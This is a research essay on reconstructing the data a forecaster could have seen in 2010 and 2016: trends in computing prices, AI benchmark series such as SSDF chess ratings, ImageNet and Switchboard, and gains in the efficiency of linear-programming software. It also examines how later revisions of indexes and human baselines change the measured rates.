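Jonathan Koomey's series on the energy efficiency of computing was public before the 2010 cutoff, although it is well known from a 2011 journal article. *Assessing trends in the electrical efficiency of computation over time* (Koomey 2010), a talk given on 16 November 2010, presented the main result, that computations per kilowatt-hour had doubled every 1.6 years since the 1940s. The slides cite a report of the same name, dated 17 August 2009, with a web address in Intel's online press room. The series therefore belongs in the 2010 vintage, with its values taken from the 2009 report rather than the 2011 article.

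Koomey later looked more closely at the years after 2000. He explains in *Our latest on energy efficiency of computing over time* that the 2011 data already showed a slowdown, to a doubling time of 2.6 years at peak output, because smaller transistors no longer brought the same savings in power. If the 2009 report had the same figures for those years, a careful reader could have found the slowdown in 2010, but the published headline figure was still 1.6 years.

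Other work pointed towards acceleration. Farmer, Gonzales and colleagues tested six long series on information storage, transmission and processing, five of which went back to the nineteenth century, and rejected steady exponential growth in all six. In the published version, the data remained compatible with growth whose doubling time keeps getting shorter. The working paper's number, 10-11-030, suggests November 2010, but using it in a test set would require firmer evidence of the date.

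According to AI Impacts' *Preliminary prices for human-level hardware*, Moravec had by 2009 pushed back his forecast of human-level machines, seemingly because he thought computing costs had been falling more slowly since 1990. AI Impacts knew of no evidence for such a slowdown. It also contradicts Moravec's own 1998 chart, in which costs fell fastest in the 1990s.

### What had been added by the end of 2016

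In a May 2014 post, *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology*, Luke Muehlhauser and Rieber discussed Kurzweil's claim that every basic measure of information technology grows exponentially. They described trends of both kinds. A forecaster in 2016 therefore had a warning against assuming that one famous curve applied to all hardware.

AI Impacts collected the long price series on its website in 2015. The current version of its *Trends in the cost of computing* says that computing per dollar grew tenfold about every four years over the last quarter century, but more slowly over the past six to eight years, at a rate of tenfold every 10 to 16 years. The slower rate comes from data for about 2011 to 2017, so it cannot have been on the page in 2015 and does not belong in a 2016 vintage.

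In April 2015, Grace (2015) checked Moravec's 1998 chart against prices at the time. The chart implied about $1 per GFLOPS for 2015, and AI Impacts had found $3. The comparison required converting MIPS to FLOP/s with a relationship from the brain emulation roadmap, and Sandberg and Bostrom had warned that this conversion varied between machines by at least a factor of 100. So although the two figures look very close for an 18-year extrapolation, the check can't distinguish a good forecast from one that was ten times too high or too low.

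Many people used a table of the cheapest known systems in Wikipedia's article on FLOPS. AI Impacts plotted it in 2013 dollars and found that the price of a GFLOPS had fallen tenfold every 3.9 years over 54 years. From 1997 it fell tenfold about every three years, halving in just under a year. The table had very few entries for the years before 1997.

Wikipedia keeps every past version of an article with the time of the edit, so a researcher can restore the table as it stood on 31 December 2016. The table's growth rate needs more caution, because editors chose systems that were unusually cheap and the type of system changed over time. The 2007 entry for Microwulf, a small home-built cluster, gives $48 per GFLOPS based on a speed its makers had measured. Later entries include game consoles and graphics cards at their theoretical top speed. This change makes prices seem to fall faster than they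 did.

The semiconductor industry's trade associations published their own forecast, the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors, which set out the improvements that chipmakers would need to make. Sandberg and Bostrom described the 2007 edition's projections as fairly confident up to 2016, with research problems to solve for the years to 2022. The last edition, dated 2015 but published in July 2016, predicted that transistors would stop shrinking in about 2021 because making them smaller would no longer be economical. The previous edition had predicted that shrinking would continue until at least 2028.

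A forecaster at the end of 2016 could therefore have known that the industry expected the process behind most past price falls to end. The roadmap forecast that progress would continue, with chipmakers stacking components vertically instead, but it gave no price per FLOP/s.

The listed prices and speeds of graphics cards may have been the best evidence on the price of computing for AI. Nvidia launched the GTX 580, the card used for AlexNet, in November 2010 at $499, with a top speed of 1.58 × 10^12 FLOP/s. In May 2016 it launched the GTX 1080 at $599, with about 8.9 × 10^12 FLOP/s. Performance per dollar rose 4.7-fold in those five and a half years, doubling every 2.5 years. Forecasters could have calculated this in 2016 from data already available, although two cards from one company make a very short series.

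### The official price index for microprocessors

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes a producer price index for microprocessors, the main processors of ordinary computers. It is the closest equivalent in this field to Croushore and Stark's vintages of economic data, because the agency released it on a schedule and a later study challenged it.

The index showed prices falling rapidly from the mid-1980s to the early 2000s and barely falling in the years before 2015. Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2015), in *How Fast are Semiconductor Prices Falling?*, found this puzzling because chip performance was still improving quickly. They traced much of the slowdown to a change in how Intel, the leading producer, set its prices.

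The agency used a matched-model method, which tracks the price of the same chip from one period to the next. Suppose a chip costs $300, and a year later a chip that is 50% faster goes on sale at the same price. If Intel then cuts the old chip to $200, both chips offer the same performance per dollar, and the index records a one-third fall. If Intel leaves the old chip at $300, the index records no change, even though buyers can get 50% more performance for the same price. During the 2000s, Intel increasingly left the posted prices of its older chips unchanged when it released faster ones.

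Byrne and colleagues instead built a hedonic index, which estimates how a chip's price depends on its characteristics to compare chips of equal quality. Their index closely tracked the official one up to 2004 and then fell faster. The abstract on the working paper's web page gives the rates of decline for 2008 to 2013.

| Index, 2008–2013 | Fall per year | Cost in 2013 of what cost $100 in 2008 | Doubling time of performance per dollar |
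|---|---|---|---|
| Official producer price index | 8% | $66 | 8.3 years |
| Byrne and colleagues | 43% | $6 | 1.2 years |

At the end of 2010, a forecaster who trusted the official index would have seen a sharp slowdown, and Byrne and colleagues had not yet published a hedonic index to correct it. Specialists already knew about the question. *Shifting Trends in Semiconductor Prices and the Pace of Technological Progress* (Aizcorbe, Oliner and Sichel, 2006) had gone through four versions between 2003 and 2006.

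Both indexes were available by the end of 2016. The working paper came out in April 2015, and NBER's *How Fast Are Semiconductor Prices Falling?* (2015) summarised it for general readers that July. The Federal Reserve issued a revised version by Byrne and colleagues in January 2017, so a 2016 test has to use the 2015 version.

The correction is persuasive for the early part of the slowdown, because the two methods agreed until Intel's pricing changed. The exact rate of 43% is less certain, because a hedonic index depends on the chosen measure of performance and posted prices leave out any private discounts for large buyers. The index also leaves out graphics processors, which AI training was moving to by 2013.

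### What later studies found, and why their rates differ

The revision to the official index made progress look faster, but later work on graphics chips made it look slower than it had in the 2010 series. AI Impacts found that the price of computing on the cheapest hardware fell tenfold every 10 to 16 years, which means that computing per dollar doubled every 3.0 to 4.8 years, with no sign of further slowing between 2011 and 2017.

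Epoch AI's 2022 study of 470 graphics chips released between 2006 and 2021 found that performance per dollar doubled about every 2.5 years. The doubling time was 2.1 years for the chips that AI researchers typically used and just under 3 years for the fastest chips available at any time. Epoch's 2023 study of machine-learning hardware found doubling times of 2.1 years for AI chips and 2.5 years for graphics chips in general. A 2024 estimate put the improvement for AI chips at about 30% a year, or a doubling time of 2.6 years.

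These differences come partly from choices that a reconstruction has to make as well.

The price of computing depends on which product is measured. A computer's price includes much more than its processor. Nordhaus gives the example of a Dell computer that sold for $809 in late 2005, with a processor that cost $218 on its own. Disks, ports and assembly get cheaper more slowly than computation. This is one reason the official price index for computers and peripherals fell by only about 18% a year from 1990 to 2004, while Nordhaus found that the price of computing power fell by 57.5% a year from 1990 to 2002. Supercomputers cost more per operation than personal computers. IBM's Blue Horizon listed at about $30,000 per GFLOPS in 2002, about 34 times the price per GFLOPS of a Dell personal computer in 2004.

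Nordhaus compared two sets of test programs on the same 30 personal computers, sold between December 1998 and November 1999. Performance per dollar improved by 38% a year when measured by one set and 24% when measured by the other. He asked the publishers of both about the gap and got no explanation.

Chips process shorter numbers faster, so the price of computing also depends on the number format. A 2020 AI Impacts study of graphics cards found that a tenfold price fall took about 17 years for 32-bit operations, 10 years for 16-bit operations, and 5 years for 16-bit operations that combine a multiplication and an addition in one step. If a series switches from 32-bit to 16-bit speeds halfway through, it will show a jump that reflects both a change in how people use chips and a fall in price. For a 2010 or 2016 reconstruction, 32-bit speeds are the consistent choice, because researchers then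 trained models mostly in that format.

The doubling time depends on which price is used. Nvidia first sold its own edition of the GTX 1080 at $699, and using that price instead of $599 lengthens the doubling time since the GTX 580 from 2.5 to 2.8 years. Street prices can differ from list prices by much more. In 2017 cryptocurrency miners bought so many graphics cards that shops charged well above list price, so a series of street prices that ends in that year will understate technical progress.

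**Inflation.** Adjusting for inflation makes little difference between 2010 and 2016, when US consumer prices rose only about 10%, but it matters over a long series. Prices rose roughly tenfold from 1944 to 2003, the period of McCallum's list. Without the adjustment, tenfold growth at Sandberg and Bostrom's rate would have taken about 6.2 years instead of 5.6 over that period.

### The expected price fall from 2010 to 2016

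The worked example uses two series of the time to project what computing that cost $100 at the end of 2010 would cost at the end of 2016. One series is from Nordhaus and the other is from Sandberg and Bostrom. They make a good pair because both relied on McCallum's list, and they differ largely because they used different spans of past data.

A forecaster using Nordhaus would extend the most recent rate, 60.8% a year from 1995. Computing per dollar then grows by a factor of

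e^(0.608 × 6) = 38.

Sandberg and Bostrom's formula uses the average since the 1940s, and includes a factor of 0.88 because floating-point speed had grown more slowly than MIPS. It gives

10^(0.88 × 6 / 5.6) = 8.8.

With their range of 3.5 to 8.7 years in place of 5.6, growth is anywhere from 4-fold to 32-fold.

| Source of the rate | Growth in computing per dollar, 2010–2016 | Cost in 2016 of what cost $100 in 2010 |
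|---|---|---|
| **Expected in 2010** | | |
| Nordhaus, rate from 1995 | 38-fold | $2.60 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, middle estimate | 8.8-fold | $11 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, full range | 4.0- to 32-fold | $3 to $25 |
| **Measured later** | | |
| Epoch AI, chips used for AI | 7.2-fold | $14 |
| Epoch AI, all graphics chips | 5.3-fold | $19 |
| AI Impacts, cheapest hardware | 2.4- to 4.0-fold | $25 to $42 |

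(The later rates are averages over somewhat different periods, applied here to the six years.)

Both central forecasts were too optimistic. Nordhaus's recent rate overstates the growth for all graphics chips by a factor of about 7, while the long-run average overstates it by a factor of 1.7. The long-run average was closer because it covered six decades, and growth after 1995 had been unusually fast. The range from the brain emulation roadmap includes both of Epoch AI's figures.

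The results look much closer when expressed as percentage falls in price. Nordhaus's rate implies a fall of 97%, and Epoch AI's figure for all graphics chips implies 81%. The growth factors show the gap clearly and are the better measure for planning how much computation a fixed budget will buy.

The ranking changes if the forecasts are judged against microprocessor prices. At the 2008–2013 rates of decline, computing that cost $100 in 2010 would cost $19 in 2013 on the corrected index of Byrne and colleagues and $78 on the official index. Nordhaus's trend implies $16, and Sandberg and Bostrom's MIPS trend implies $29. Nordhaus's forecast, the more aggressive of the two, is therefore close to the corrected figure, while both forecasts are far below the official one.

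## Measures of AI performance: series of the time and their revisions

The computing-price series can all be converted, at least roughly, into operations per dollar, but AI performance has no common unit. Researchers tested each kind of program on its own task, and a chess rating can't be converted into a speech-recognition error rate. The performance records are still easier to reconstruct than training compute, because most were published as series and we know who compiled them.

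### Series a forecaster could look up in 2010

| Task | Publisher and first year | Measure | Last result before the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF), 1984 | Elo rating | 3213, September 2010 |
| Transcribing English telephone calls | National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), 1990s | Word error rate | 13.5%, 2004 |
| Translation into English | NIST, 2001 | BLEU score | Round of 2009 |
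| Finding objects in photographs | PASCAL, a European research network, 2005 | Average precision | About 37%, 2010 |
| Reading handwritten digits (MNIST) | Yann LeCun's website, 1998 | Error rate | 0.35%, 2010 |

An Elo rating summarises game results. If one player is rated d points above another, the stronger player should take a share of the points equal to

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)),

which is 64% for a lead of 100 points and 76% for a lead of 200. The SSDF plays chess programs against one another on standard machines and publishes a new list once or more a year. The last list before the 2010 cutoff, which Karlsson (2010) posted as *SSDF Rating List 2010-09-09*, drew on 119,439 games by 311 computers. A program called Deep Rybka 3 led it, with a margin of error of about 25 points.

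Word error rate is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. Harper (2011), in *Babel*, gives the example of a program that transcribes "recognize speech" as "wreck a nice beach". In a six-word sentence, those two wrong words and two added words give an error rate of 67%.

Harper also reproduces a NIST chart, labelled May 2009, of NIST's speech tests since 1988. A band at 2% to 4% marks human transcribers. Harper's slides are from May 2011, so they don't prove that the public had this version in 2010. NIST's *Speech to Text* has an earlier version with an axis that ends in 2003.

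BLEU scores a translation by how many short word sequences it shares with human translations. A NIST page archived in September 2008 lists the agency's translation tests as "2001 - present". NIST chose new texts for each round, so scores from different rounds are hard to compare. Google's system scored 0.51 on Arabic in 2005 and 0.43 in 2006, but nobody thought the system had got worse.

The PASCAL contest also used new photographs each year. Its best score for finding objects rose from about 17% in 2007 to about 37% in 2010, but in 2010 the organisers changed how they calculated average precision. A forecaster would have had to read their rules to know that the 2010 score was calculated differently from the earlier ones.

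### Two trends as they looked in 2010

Chess seemed the most regular series. Sonas (2003), in *Physical Strength and Chess Expertise*, estimated that the top programs on the SSDF list gained about 70 points a year, 40 from faster machines and 30 from better software. At that rate, the top rating would have risen from Deep Rybka's 3213 in 2010 to 3633 in 2016, but the leader in February 2017 had 3363, 270 points lower.

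Most of the error comes from the hardware used for testing. In 2008 the SSDF moved to a faster computer, built around Intel's Q6600 processor, after criticism of its outdated hardware, according to the chess news site ChessBase. The program Fritz 11, which ran in a multiprocessor version on the new machine, gained 166 points from the move. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* finds a jump in 2008 worth four years of ordinary progress and attributes part of it to the hardware. The SSDF was still using the same machine in early 2017, so from 2010 the leading ratings rose through software alone. At 30 points a year, the forecast would have been 3393, which is very close to the actual rating. But a forecaster in 2010 could not have known that the testers would keep the same computer for so long.

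The trend in speech recognition is less clear. The deep learning textbook that counted neurons describes error rates as stagnant from about 2000 until deep learning cut them by up to half, but records from the time show rapid progress for at least part of that period. Prasad, Matsoukas and colleagues (2005) reported an error rate of 13.5% on telephone speech in NIST's 2004 evaluation, a relative reduction of 22.8% from their 2003 system, which implies a rate of about 17.5% for 2003. *The IBM 2004 Conversational Telephony System for Rich Transcription*, by Soltau, Kingsbury and colleagues, reports that IBM's 2004 system made about 21% fewer errors on the 2003 test recordings than the previous year's best system.

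NIST's *Rich Transcription Evaluation* lists English telephone speech for the last time in autumn 2004, when the official series ended. From 2005 to 2009 it lists only meetings, which were much harder to transcribe. Fiscus, Radde and colleagues give a lowest error rate of 30.0% in 2005 for meetings recorded with several distant microphones. A chart of whatever NIST tested each year would therefore show error rates jumping up when the task changed.

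A forecaster at the end of 2010 could have drawn opposite conclusions from this record. If error rates had kept falling by 22.8% a year after 2004, they would have reached 4%, the top of NIST's range for human error, by the middle of 2009. If progress had stalled, as the textbook later suggested, the forecaster could not have given a date for reaching that level. Because years were missing from the record after 2004, there was little official evidence to show which conclusion was right.

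The drop "by up to half" also needs care, because it compares methods rather than record error rates. In 2011 Microsoft researchers used a deep network to reduce errors on a telephone speech test called Switchboard from 27.4% to 18.5%. Both systems learned from about 300 hours of speech, while IBM's 2004 system had used 2,100 hours. The new method was much better with the same data, but these figures don't show that the best available error rate had suddenly fallen by a third.

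NIST's sponsors knew that changing the recordings spoiled comparisons. *STT Overview* (Woodland, 2004) describes a second set that stayed the same from year to year so that they could track progress. Only laboratories in the programme could use it, and its detailed results and transcripts were not released. The 13.5% figure comes from this set. It was published, so it belongs in the 2010 vintage, but an outsider could not have checked it or extended the series.

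### What had been added by the end of 2016

| Task | Publisher and first year | Measure | Last result before the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming objects in photographs (ImageNet) | Annual contest run by university researchers, 2010 | Top-5 error | 3.0%, September 2016 |
| Atari video games | Arcade Learning Environment, 2012 | Score relative to a human tester | 880% on average, November 2016 |
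| Predicting the next word (One Billion Word) | Google, 2013 | Perplexity | 23.7, February 2016 |
| English to French translation | Annual translation workshop, 2014 test | BLEU score | 41.2, September 2016 |
| Switchboard telephone calls | NIST's test of 2000, results from laboratories | Word error rate | 5.9%, October 2016 |
| Chess | SSDF, 1984 | Elo rating | List of 13 August 2016, leader near 3360 |

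(The translation workshop reports BLEU out of 100, while NIST's scores run from 0 to 1.)

For chess programs, a 2016 test needs ratings from the SSDF list of 13 August 2016. The index of dated lists in Chess Programming Wiki's *SSDF* shows that the next list came out on 15 February 2017, soon after the cutoff. That later list, in Sandin (2017), *THE SSDF RATING LIST 2017-02-15*, has Komodo 9.1 first at 3363. Komodo is not one of the two programs Sandin describes as new, so it was already on the August list, probably with a slightly different rating. The August 2015 list, in Sandin (2015), *THE SSDF RATING LIST 2015-08-13*, had Stockfish 6 first at 3334.

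ImageNet was the series most people cited as evidence of the deep learning boom. A program gets five guesses at the main object in a photograph, and top-5 error is the share of photographs for which all five are wrong. The textbook reports that this error fell from 26.1% to 15.3% in 2012, when AlexNet won. Its 2015 draft adds 6.5% for the 2014 contest and below 5% for 2015 results from outside the contest. The 2016 printed edition instead gives 3.6%, from the 2015 contest.

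These small differences between sources are typical. The organisers' figure for the 2014 winner was 6.7%. AlexNet's 15.3% came from a version trained on extra photographs, and the version without them had an error rate of 16.4%. Errors fell very fast whichever figures are used. From 15.3% in 2012 to 3.0% in 2016, the error rate halved about every 20 months.

Extending the trend is less straightforward, because an error rate can't go below zero. The winning error in the first contest, in 2010, was 28.2%. A straight line from there to 2016 falls by 4.2 percentage points a year and reaches zero during 2017. A curve with a constant halving time never reaches zero, but using one means assuming that the last few mistakes are no harder to remove than the first. A forecaster at the end of 2010 had only the 28.2% figure, so there was no trend to extend.

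For Atari games, researchers reported a program's margin over random play as a percentage of a human tester's margin. The average of 880% is less impressive than it sounds, because a few games with enormous scores can dominate an average, and because the tester in DeepMind's original comparison had practised each game for only about two hours.

Perplexity measures how uncertain a program is about the next word. A program with a perplexity of 24 is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 24 equally likely words. On the One Billion Word collection, the best combination of several models had a perplexity of about 44 at the end of 2013 and 23.7 in February 2016. The best single model of 2016 had a perplexity of 30.0, so anyone building a series has to decide whether to include combinations. Perplexity also depends on the text and the vocabulary, so results from different collections shouldn't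 be plotted on one trend line.

### Why there was no single index

A forecaster could have listed all these series side by side, but putting them on a common scale requires either systems that take several of the tests or tests that share some questions. In 2010 and 2016 almost every system did only one job. Deep Rybka and the speech recognisers could not take each other's tests, so a forecaster could not tell whether a gain of 100 Elo points in chess represented more progress than a two-point drop in word error rate.

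Dividing each score by human performance would give a rough common scale. But this fails for chess, where computers had passed the world champion in 1997, and for many other tasks nobody had measured human performance carefully. The forecaster could also average the yearly percentage improvements, but the result would depend mainly on the choice of tasks and their weights. Such an index could be calculated today from figures of the time, but its weights would reflect what people now consider important.

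Before the 2016 cutoff, even plain collections of AI performance results were only partial. They included a web page by the researcher Rodrigo Benenson that had ranked results on image tests since 2013, and Grace's 2013 study of algorithmic progress. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, published its AI progress metrics in June 2017. The AI Index, a project based at Stanford University, issued its first report that November, and Papers with Code followed in 2018.

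### How the chess scale moved

The SSDF's ratings depend on games between computers, which determine only the differences between programs. To set the overall level, the association needed games against people with known ratings. The Chess Programming Wiki lists six reductions to all the ratings between 1985 and 1989, totaling about 180 points, and another of 100 points in August 2000.

Sonas quotes Karlsson's explanation of the last revision. The list's rating level had been based on 337 tournament games against Swedish players between 1987 and 1991, and the association had not managed to play more for years. By 2000, the best programs were clearly getting lower ratings against people than the list predicted. Karlsson therefore used recent games between computers and rated players (about 100 games, according to Sonas) and lowered every program's rating by 100 points.

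(Karlsson also wrote that the level had been unchanged since the summer of 1991. The wiki's table has no entry for that year, so it may be incomplete.)

At 70 points a year, the 100-point reduction cancels about 17 months of progress. A chart that joins the lists as printed shows the leading programs getting worse in 2000, although no program had lost strength. Lowering the earlier ratings by 100 points removes the dip, but the chart then no longer matches the ratings a reader would have found in 1999. The two charts also give different growth rates for any period that includes August 2000.

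The 100-point reduction may not have been the right correction. Sonas argued in 2003 that the ratings had begun to drift upwards again, because a program that searches deeper has a greater advantage over another program than over a person. Before the change, Tomic (2000) objected in the forum discussion *How Should SSDF Recalibrate* that the list exaggerated the gaps between programs. The top ratings were too high and the bottom ones too low, so lowering them all equally would correct the top ratings but make the bottom ones less accurate.

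Ratings also change without announcement, because each new list recalculates every program's rating from a larger set of games. The table compares the September 2010 and February 2017 ratings of programs listed with the same software and computer on both dates.

| Program and machine | 2010 list | 2017 list | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Rybka 3, Q6600 | 3213 | 3193 | −20 |
| Naum 4.2, Q6600 | 3168 | 3146 | −22 |
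| Deep Shredder 12, Q6600 | 3117 | 3103 | −14 |
| Glaurung 2.2, Q6600 | 3000 | 2993 | −7 |
| Naum 4, Athlon | 2992 | 3000 | +8 |
| Fritz 12, Athlon | 2939 | 2955 | +16 |

Most of these changes are within the margin of error for a single program, but together they form a pattern. Of the programs on both lists, all 13 on the faster machine lost points, while three of the four on the slower Athlon gained. The gap between strong and weak programs narrowed slightly.

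Measured progress depends on which year's rating is used for Deep Rybka 3. Komodo's 3363 is 150 points above the 2010 rating and 170 points above the 2017 rating. The 170-point gap is the right measure of growth because both ratings come from the 2017 vintage.

Present-day chess series make such checks difficult. Our World in Data's *Highest chess rating ever achieved by computers* (2024) takes its figures up to 2019 from Chess.com, which had taken them mainly from the SSDF. AI Impacts copied its series from Wikipedia and notes that it did not verify the values. Users of either series should check whether the ratings from before August 2000 are the printed ones or 100 points lower. The dated chess lists still exist in forum archives, so there is rarely a good reason to rely on a later copy.

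### Corrected scores and faulty labels

Some corrections come within weeks. NIST (2000) released the results of its March 2000 telephone speech test on 5 April and issued several corrected versions by 11 May. The companies BBN and AT&T had each submitted results from faulty systems and later supplied repaired ones. NIST relabelled the original BBN entry as a bug and kept it beside the new results, so a researcher can restore either version. Most AI leaderboards do not allow this.

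Other corrections follow a breach of the rules. In May 2015 the Chinese company Baidu reported an ImageNet error rate of 4.58%, then the lowest reported. Contest rules allowed two submissions a week to the test server, because a team that submits often can gradually adjust its system to the hidden answers. The organisers found that Baidu had made at least 200 submissions through about 30 accounts. They barred the company for a year, and Baidu apologised.

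The textbook's draft cited two sources for error rates below 5%, Baidu's paper and one from Google. Google had reported 4.8%, so the statement still holds without Baidu's result. A series of record results would lose a data point, however. A test with a cutoff in mid-May 2015 should include Baidu's figure, because no outsider yet knew that anything was wrong with it. By the end of 2016, a careful forecaster would have left it out.

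Chess had a similar scandal in 2011, when the International Computer Games Association ruled that Rybka's author had copied code from other programs and stripped Rybka of its world championships. A later list of champions may therefore omit Rybka. The SSDF kept it, and two versions are still in the top ten of the 2017 list. Deleting Rybka from the 2010 list would lower the top rating from 3213 to 3168 because of a ruling that forecasters in 2010 could not have known about.

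Faulty labels are harder to deal with because they affect every score on a test. In 2021 Curtis Northcutt, Anish Athalye and Jonas Mueller estimated that at least 6% of the labels in ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs were wrong. Researchers use those photographs to compare systems, while the contest used a separate hidden set. The faulty labels change top-5 error by less than 6 points, since a program can include both the correct object and the faulty label in its five guesses. But when the best reported error is 3%, they could account for a good part of it.

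The same study found 15 faulty labels among the 10,000 test digits of MNIST. That is only 0.15%, but the best programs of 2013 made just 21 mistakes. A forecaster in 2016 who saw the error rate level off at 0.21% might have concluded that progress had slowed, when the test had almost no room left for improvement.

None of these label corrections belong in a 2010 or 2016 vintage.

### Human level on the Switchboard test

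Forecasters often predict when a program will match human performance. Researchers changed the figure for human performance on Switchboard twice within six months of the 2016 cutoff.

The test consists of recorded telephone conversations between strangers and comes from NIST's March 2000 evaluation. For years researchers quoted a human error rate of about 4%, an informal estimate from the 1990s that matches the top of NIST's band. In October 2016 Microsoft measured the error rate of professional transcribers on the test at 5.9%. Its own system had the same error rate, and Microsoft announced that the system had reached human parity.

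IBM then measured human performance itself, using three transcribers and a quality check, and took the best of the three results as the human level. Speech Technology's *Speech Recognition Nears Human Accuracy* reported that IBM put the human error rate at 5.1% and its own system's at 5.5%, down from 6.9% a year earlier. IBM's system had a lower error rate than Microsoft's in 2016, but a higher one than people under the new standard. Microsoft reached 5.1% in August 2017.

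The choice matters for a forecast. IBM's system of May 2015 had an error rate of 8.0%, and Microsoft's had 5.9% 17 months later. If errors keep falling at that rate, the time t in months from October 2016 until they reach a human level h is

t = 17 × ln(5.9 / h) / ln(8.0 / 5.9).

| Human error rate | Who gave it, and when | Forecast date of human level |
|---|---|---|
| 5.9% | Microsoft, October 2016 | October 2016 |
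| 5.1% | IBM, March 2017 | June 2017 |
| 4% | Top of NIST's band, May 2009 | August 2018 |
| 2% | Bottom of NIST's band, May 2009 | Late 2021 |

The same machine data gives forecast dates five years apart, depending on which human level is used. The forecast for 5.1% was only two months early, but IBM didn't publish that human level until March 2017, so a 2016 test can't use it. The forecasts based on NIST's band were much too early. Several years later the best published rate was still 4.3%, and the researchers who achieved it warned that most of the speakers in the test also appear in the training data.

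The human figures differ partly because people can transcribe with more or less care. In 2010 the Linguistic Data Consortium, which distributes the recordings, found that careful transcribers disagreed on 4.1% to 4.5% of words in similar calls, while quick transcribers disagreed on 9.6%. Microsoft measured its usual commercial process, while IBM tried to find the best that people could do. Both are reasonable definitions of human level, but IBM's is better for judging claims that a machine has surpassed people.

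Measurements of human error differ much more on the second half of the NIST test, which consists of calls between friends and relatives. Microsoft measured a human error rate of 11.3%, and IBM measured 6.8%. Microsoft's system had an error rate of about 11%, which is close to Microsoft's human figure but over 60% higher than IBM's.

The human baseline for ImageNet was also based on limited evidence. The usual error rate of 5.1% came from one researcher who had trained for the task and labelled 1,500 photographs. A second person's error rate was about 12% on a smaller sample. Researchers in 2015 compared their systems with the 5.1% figure, so it belongs in the 2016 vintage, but a test should record it as one person's score.

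### Why today's combined measures belong to neither vintage

Two present-day measures compare AI systems across many different tasks, which no index could do in 2016. METR's time horizon is the length of task that a system completes half the time, with length measured by how long a skilled person needs. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index puts results from many benchmarks on one scale. Both became possible because one language model can now attempt many different tasks, and combining tests requires systems that have taken more than one of them. METR published its series in March 2025, starting with a model from 2019, and Epoch AI launched its index later that year. Neither series has any values for 2016 or earlier.

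They also have vintages of their own. Costa compared versions 1.0 and 1.1 of METR's scale using the seven systems measured on both, and fitted

log₂(new horizon) = α + β × log₂(old horizon).

If β is 1, the new version multiplies every horizon by the same factor and leaves the doubling time unchanged, much as the SSDF subtracted the same 100 points from every rating. Costa found a β of 1.21, with a 95% interval from 1.02 to 1.39. Leaving out one system at a time gave values from 1.13 to 1.28. With a β of 1.21, a hundredfold rise on the old scale becomes about a 260-fold rise on the new one, and a doubling time of seven months becomes 5.8 months. A forecaster who joined old and new values after correcting only for the average difference would still get the growth rate wrong.

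The comparison uses only seven shared systems, and the interval only just excludes 1. Costa estimates that reliably detecting a 10% departure from 1 would take about 31. The comparison is therefore good evidence that a revision can stretch a scale, but it only weakly indicates how much this one did.

Whether a revision counts as a simple shift can also depend on how the scores are expressed. Costa compared six systems on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and its harder successor MMLU-Pro. The slope was 1.31 when scores were expressed as percentages, but 0.98, close to a simple shift, when they were expressed as the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. Anyone trying to join the yearly ImageNet or PASCAL results would face the same difficulty, because those are also percentages.

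The chess lists allow the same check over a longer period. Nineteen programs appear on both the 2010 and 2017 lists with the same machine, and a straight line through their ratings has a slope of 0.97, so the scale shrank by about 3% in six years.

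## Measures of algorithmic efficiency: series of the time and their revisions

A falling error rate can come from a better method, a bigger machine or more data. To isolate the effect of the method, researchers hold the result fixed and measure how much computing each method needs to reach it. If an old method needs C₁ operations and a newer one needs C₂, the gain in algorithmic efficiency is C₁/C₂. The halving time, in which the computing needed falls by half, equals the doubling time of this gain.

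No known series on the algorithmic efficiency of neural networks dates from before the end of 2016. Forecasters had figures for other kinds of software, impressive enough that people were tempted to apply them to AI.

### The linear-programming figures of 2010

The best-known figures came out two weeks before the 2010 cutoff. On 16 December, the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) released *Designing a Digital Future* (2010), a report on federally funded computing research. In a one-page box, PCAST argued that better algorithms had sped up many computations far more than faster processors had.

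The example, from the German optimisation expert Martin Grötschel, concerns linear programming. This method finds the best plan, such as the cheapest production schedule, when costs and limits are all simple sums. According to Grötschel, one production-planning problem would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 and took about a minute in 2003. *Designing a Digital Future* credits processors with a factor of about 1,000 in that 43-million-fold gain and algorithms with a factor of 43,000.

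These numbers seem to come from a test that Robert Bixby, a developer of optimisation software, describes in his slides *Computational Progress in Linear and Mixed Integer Programming* (2015). He used one Pentium 4 computer to run three versions of a program called CPLEX on a problem with 401,640 constraints and 1,584,000 variables. The 1988 version started on 13 November 2002 and took 29.8 days. The 1997 version took 1.5 hours, and the 2003 version took 59.1 seconds, about 43,500 times as fast as the 1988 version.

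The slides don't connect this test with Grötschel, but the software gain matches, so that gain was measured. The 82 years was probably calculated by multiplying the 29.8 days by 1,000 to account for the slower computers of 1988, which gives the same figure. All three versions used the same basic method, which George Dantzig had proposed in 1947, so "algorithms" here includes better implementations of an old method.

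A single problem is weak evidence for a general rate. *A Brief History of Linear and Mixed-Integer Programming Computation* (Bixby, 2012) averages over a set of test problems, and the advantage of software almost disappears in that average.

| Test | Years | Gain from software | Gain from hardware | Halving time, software only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One production-planning problem | 1988–2003 | 43,000-fold | 1,000-fold | 12 months |
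| Average over a set of linear programs | 1988–2004 | 3,300-fold | 1,600-fold | 16 months |
| 1,852 mixed-integer problems | 1991–2007 | 29,530-fold | not given | 13 months |

(In a mixed-integer problem, some quantities must be whole numbers. PCAST rounds that gain to 30,000 and dates it 1991 to 2008.)

A forecaster in 2010 could have found both the average and the extreme case, because Bixby had shown the factors of 3,300 and 1,600 in a lecture in Montréal that May. The slide seems to have given no starting year, so the forecaster would have needed Bixby's earlier paper, which covers 1988 to 2002, to calculate a rate.

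Extending either rate for linear programs would have overestimated later progress. At a 12-month halving time, software alone would have made linear programs 64 times faster to solve between 2010 and 2016, but Bixby reported in 2015 that there had been little progress since 2004. Mixed-integer software kept improving, and a newer program, Gurobi, became 38.6 times faster between 2009 and 2015.

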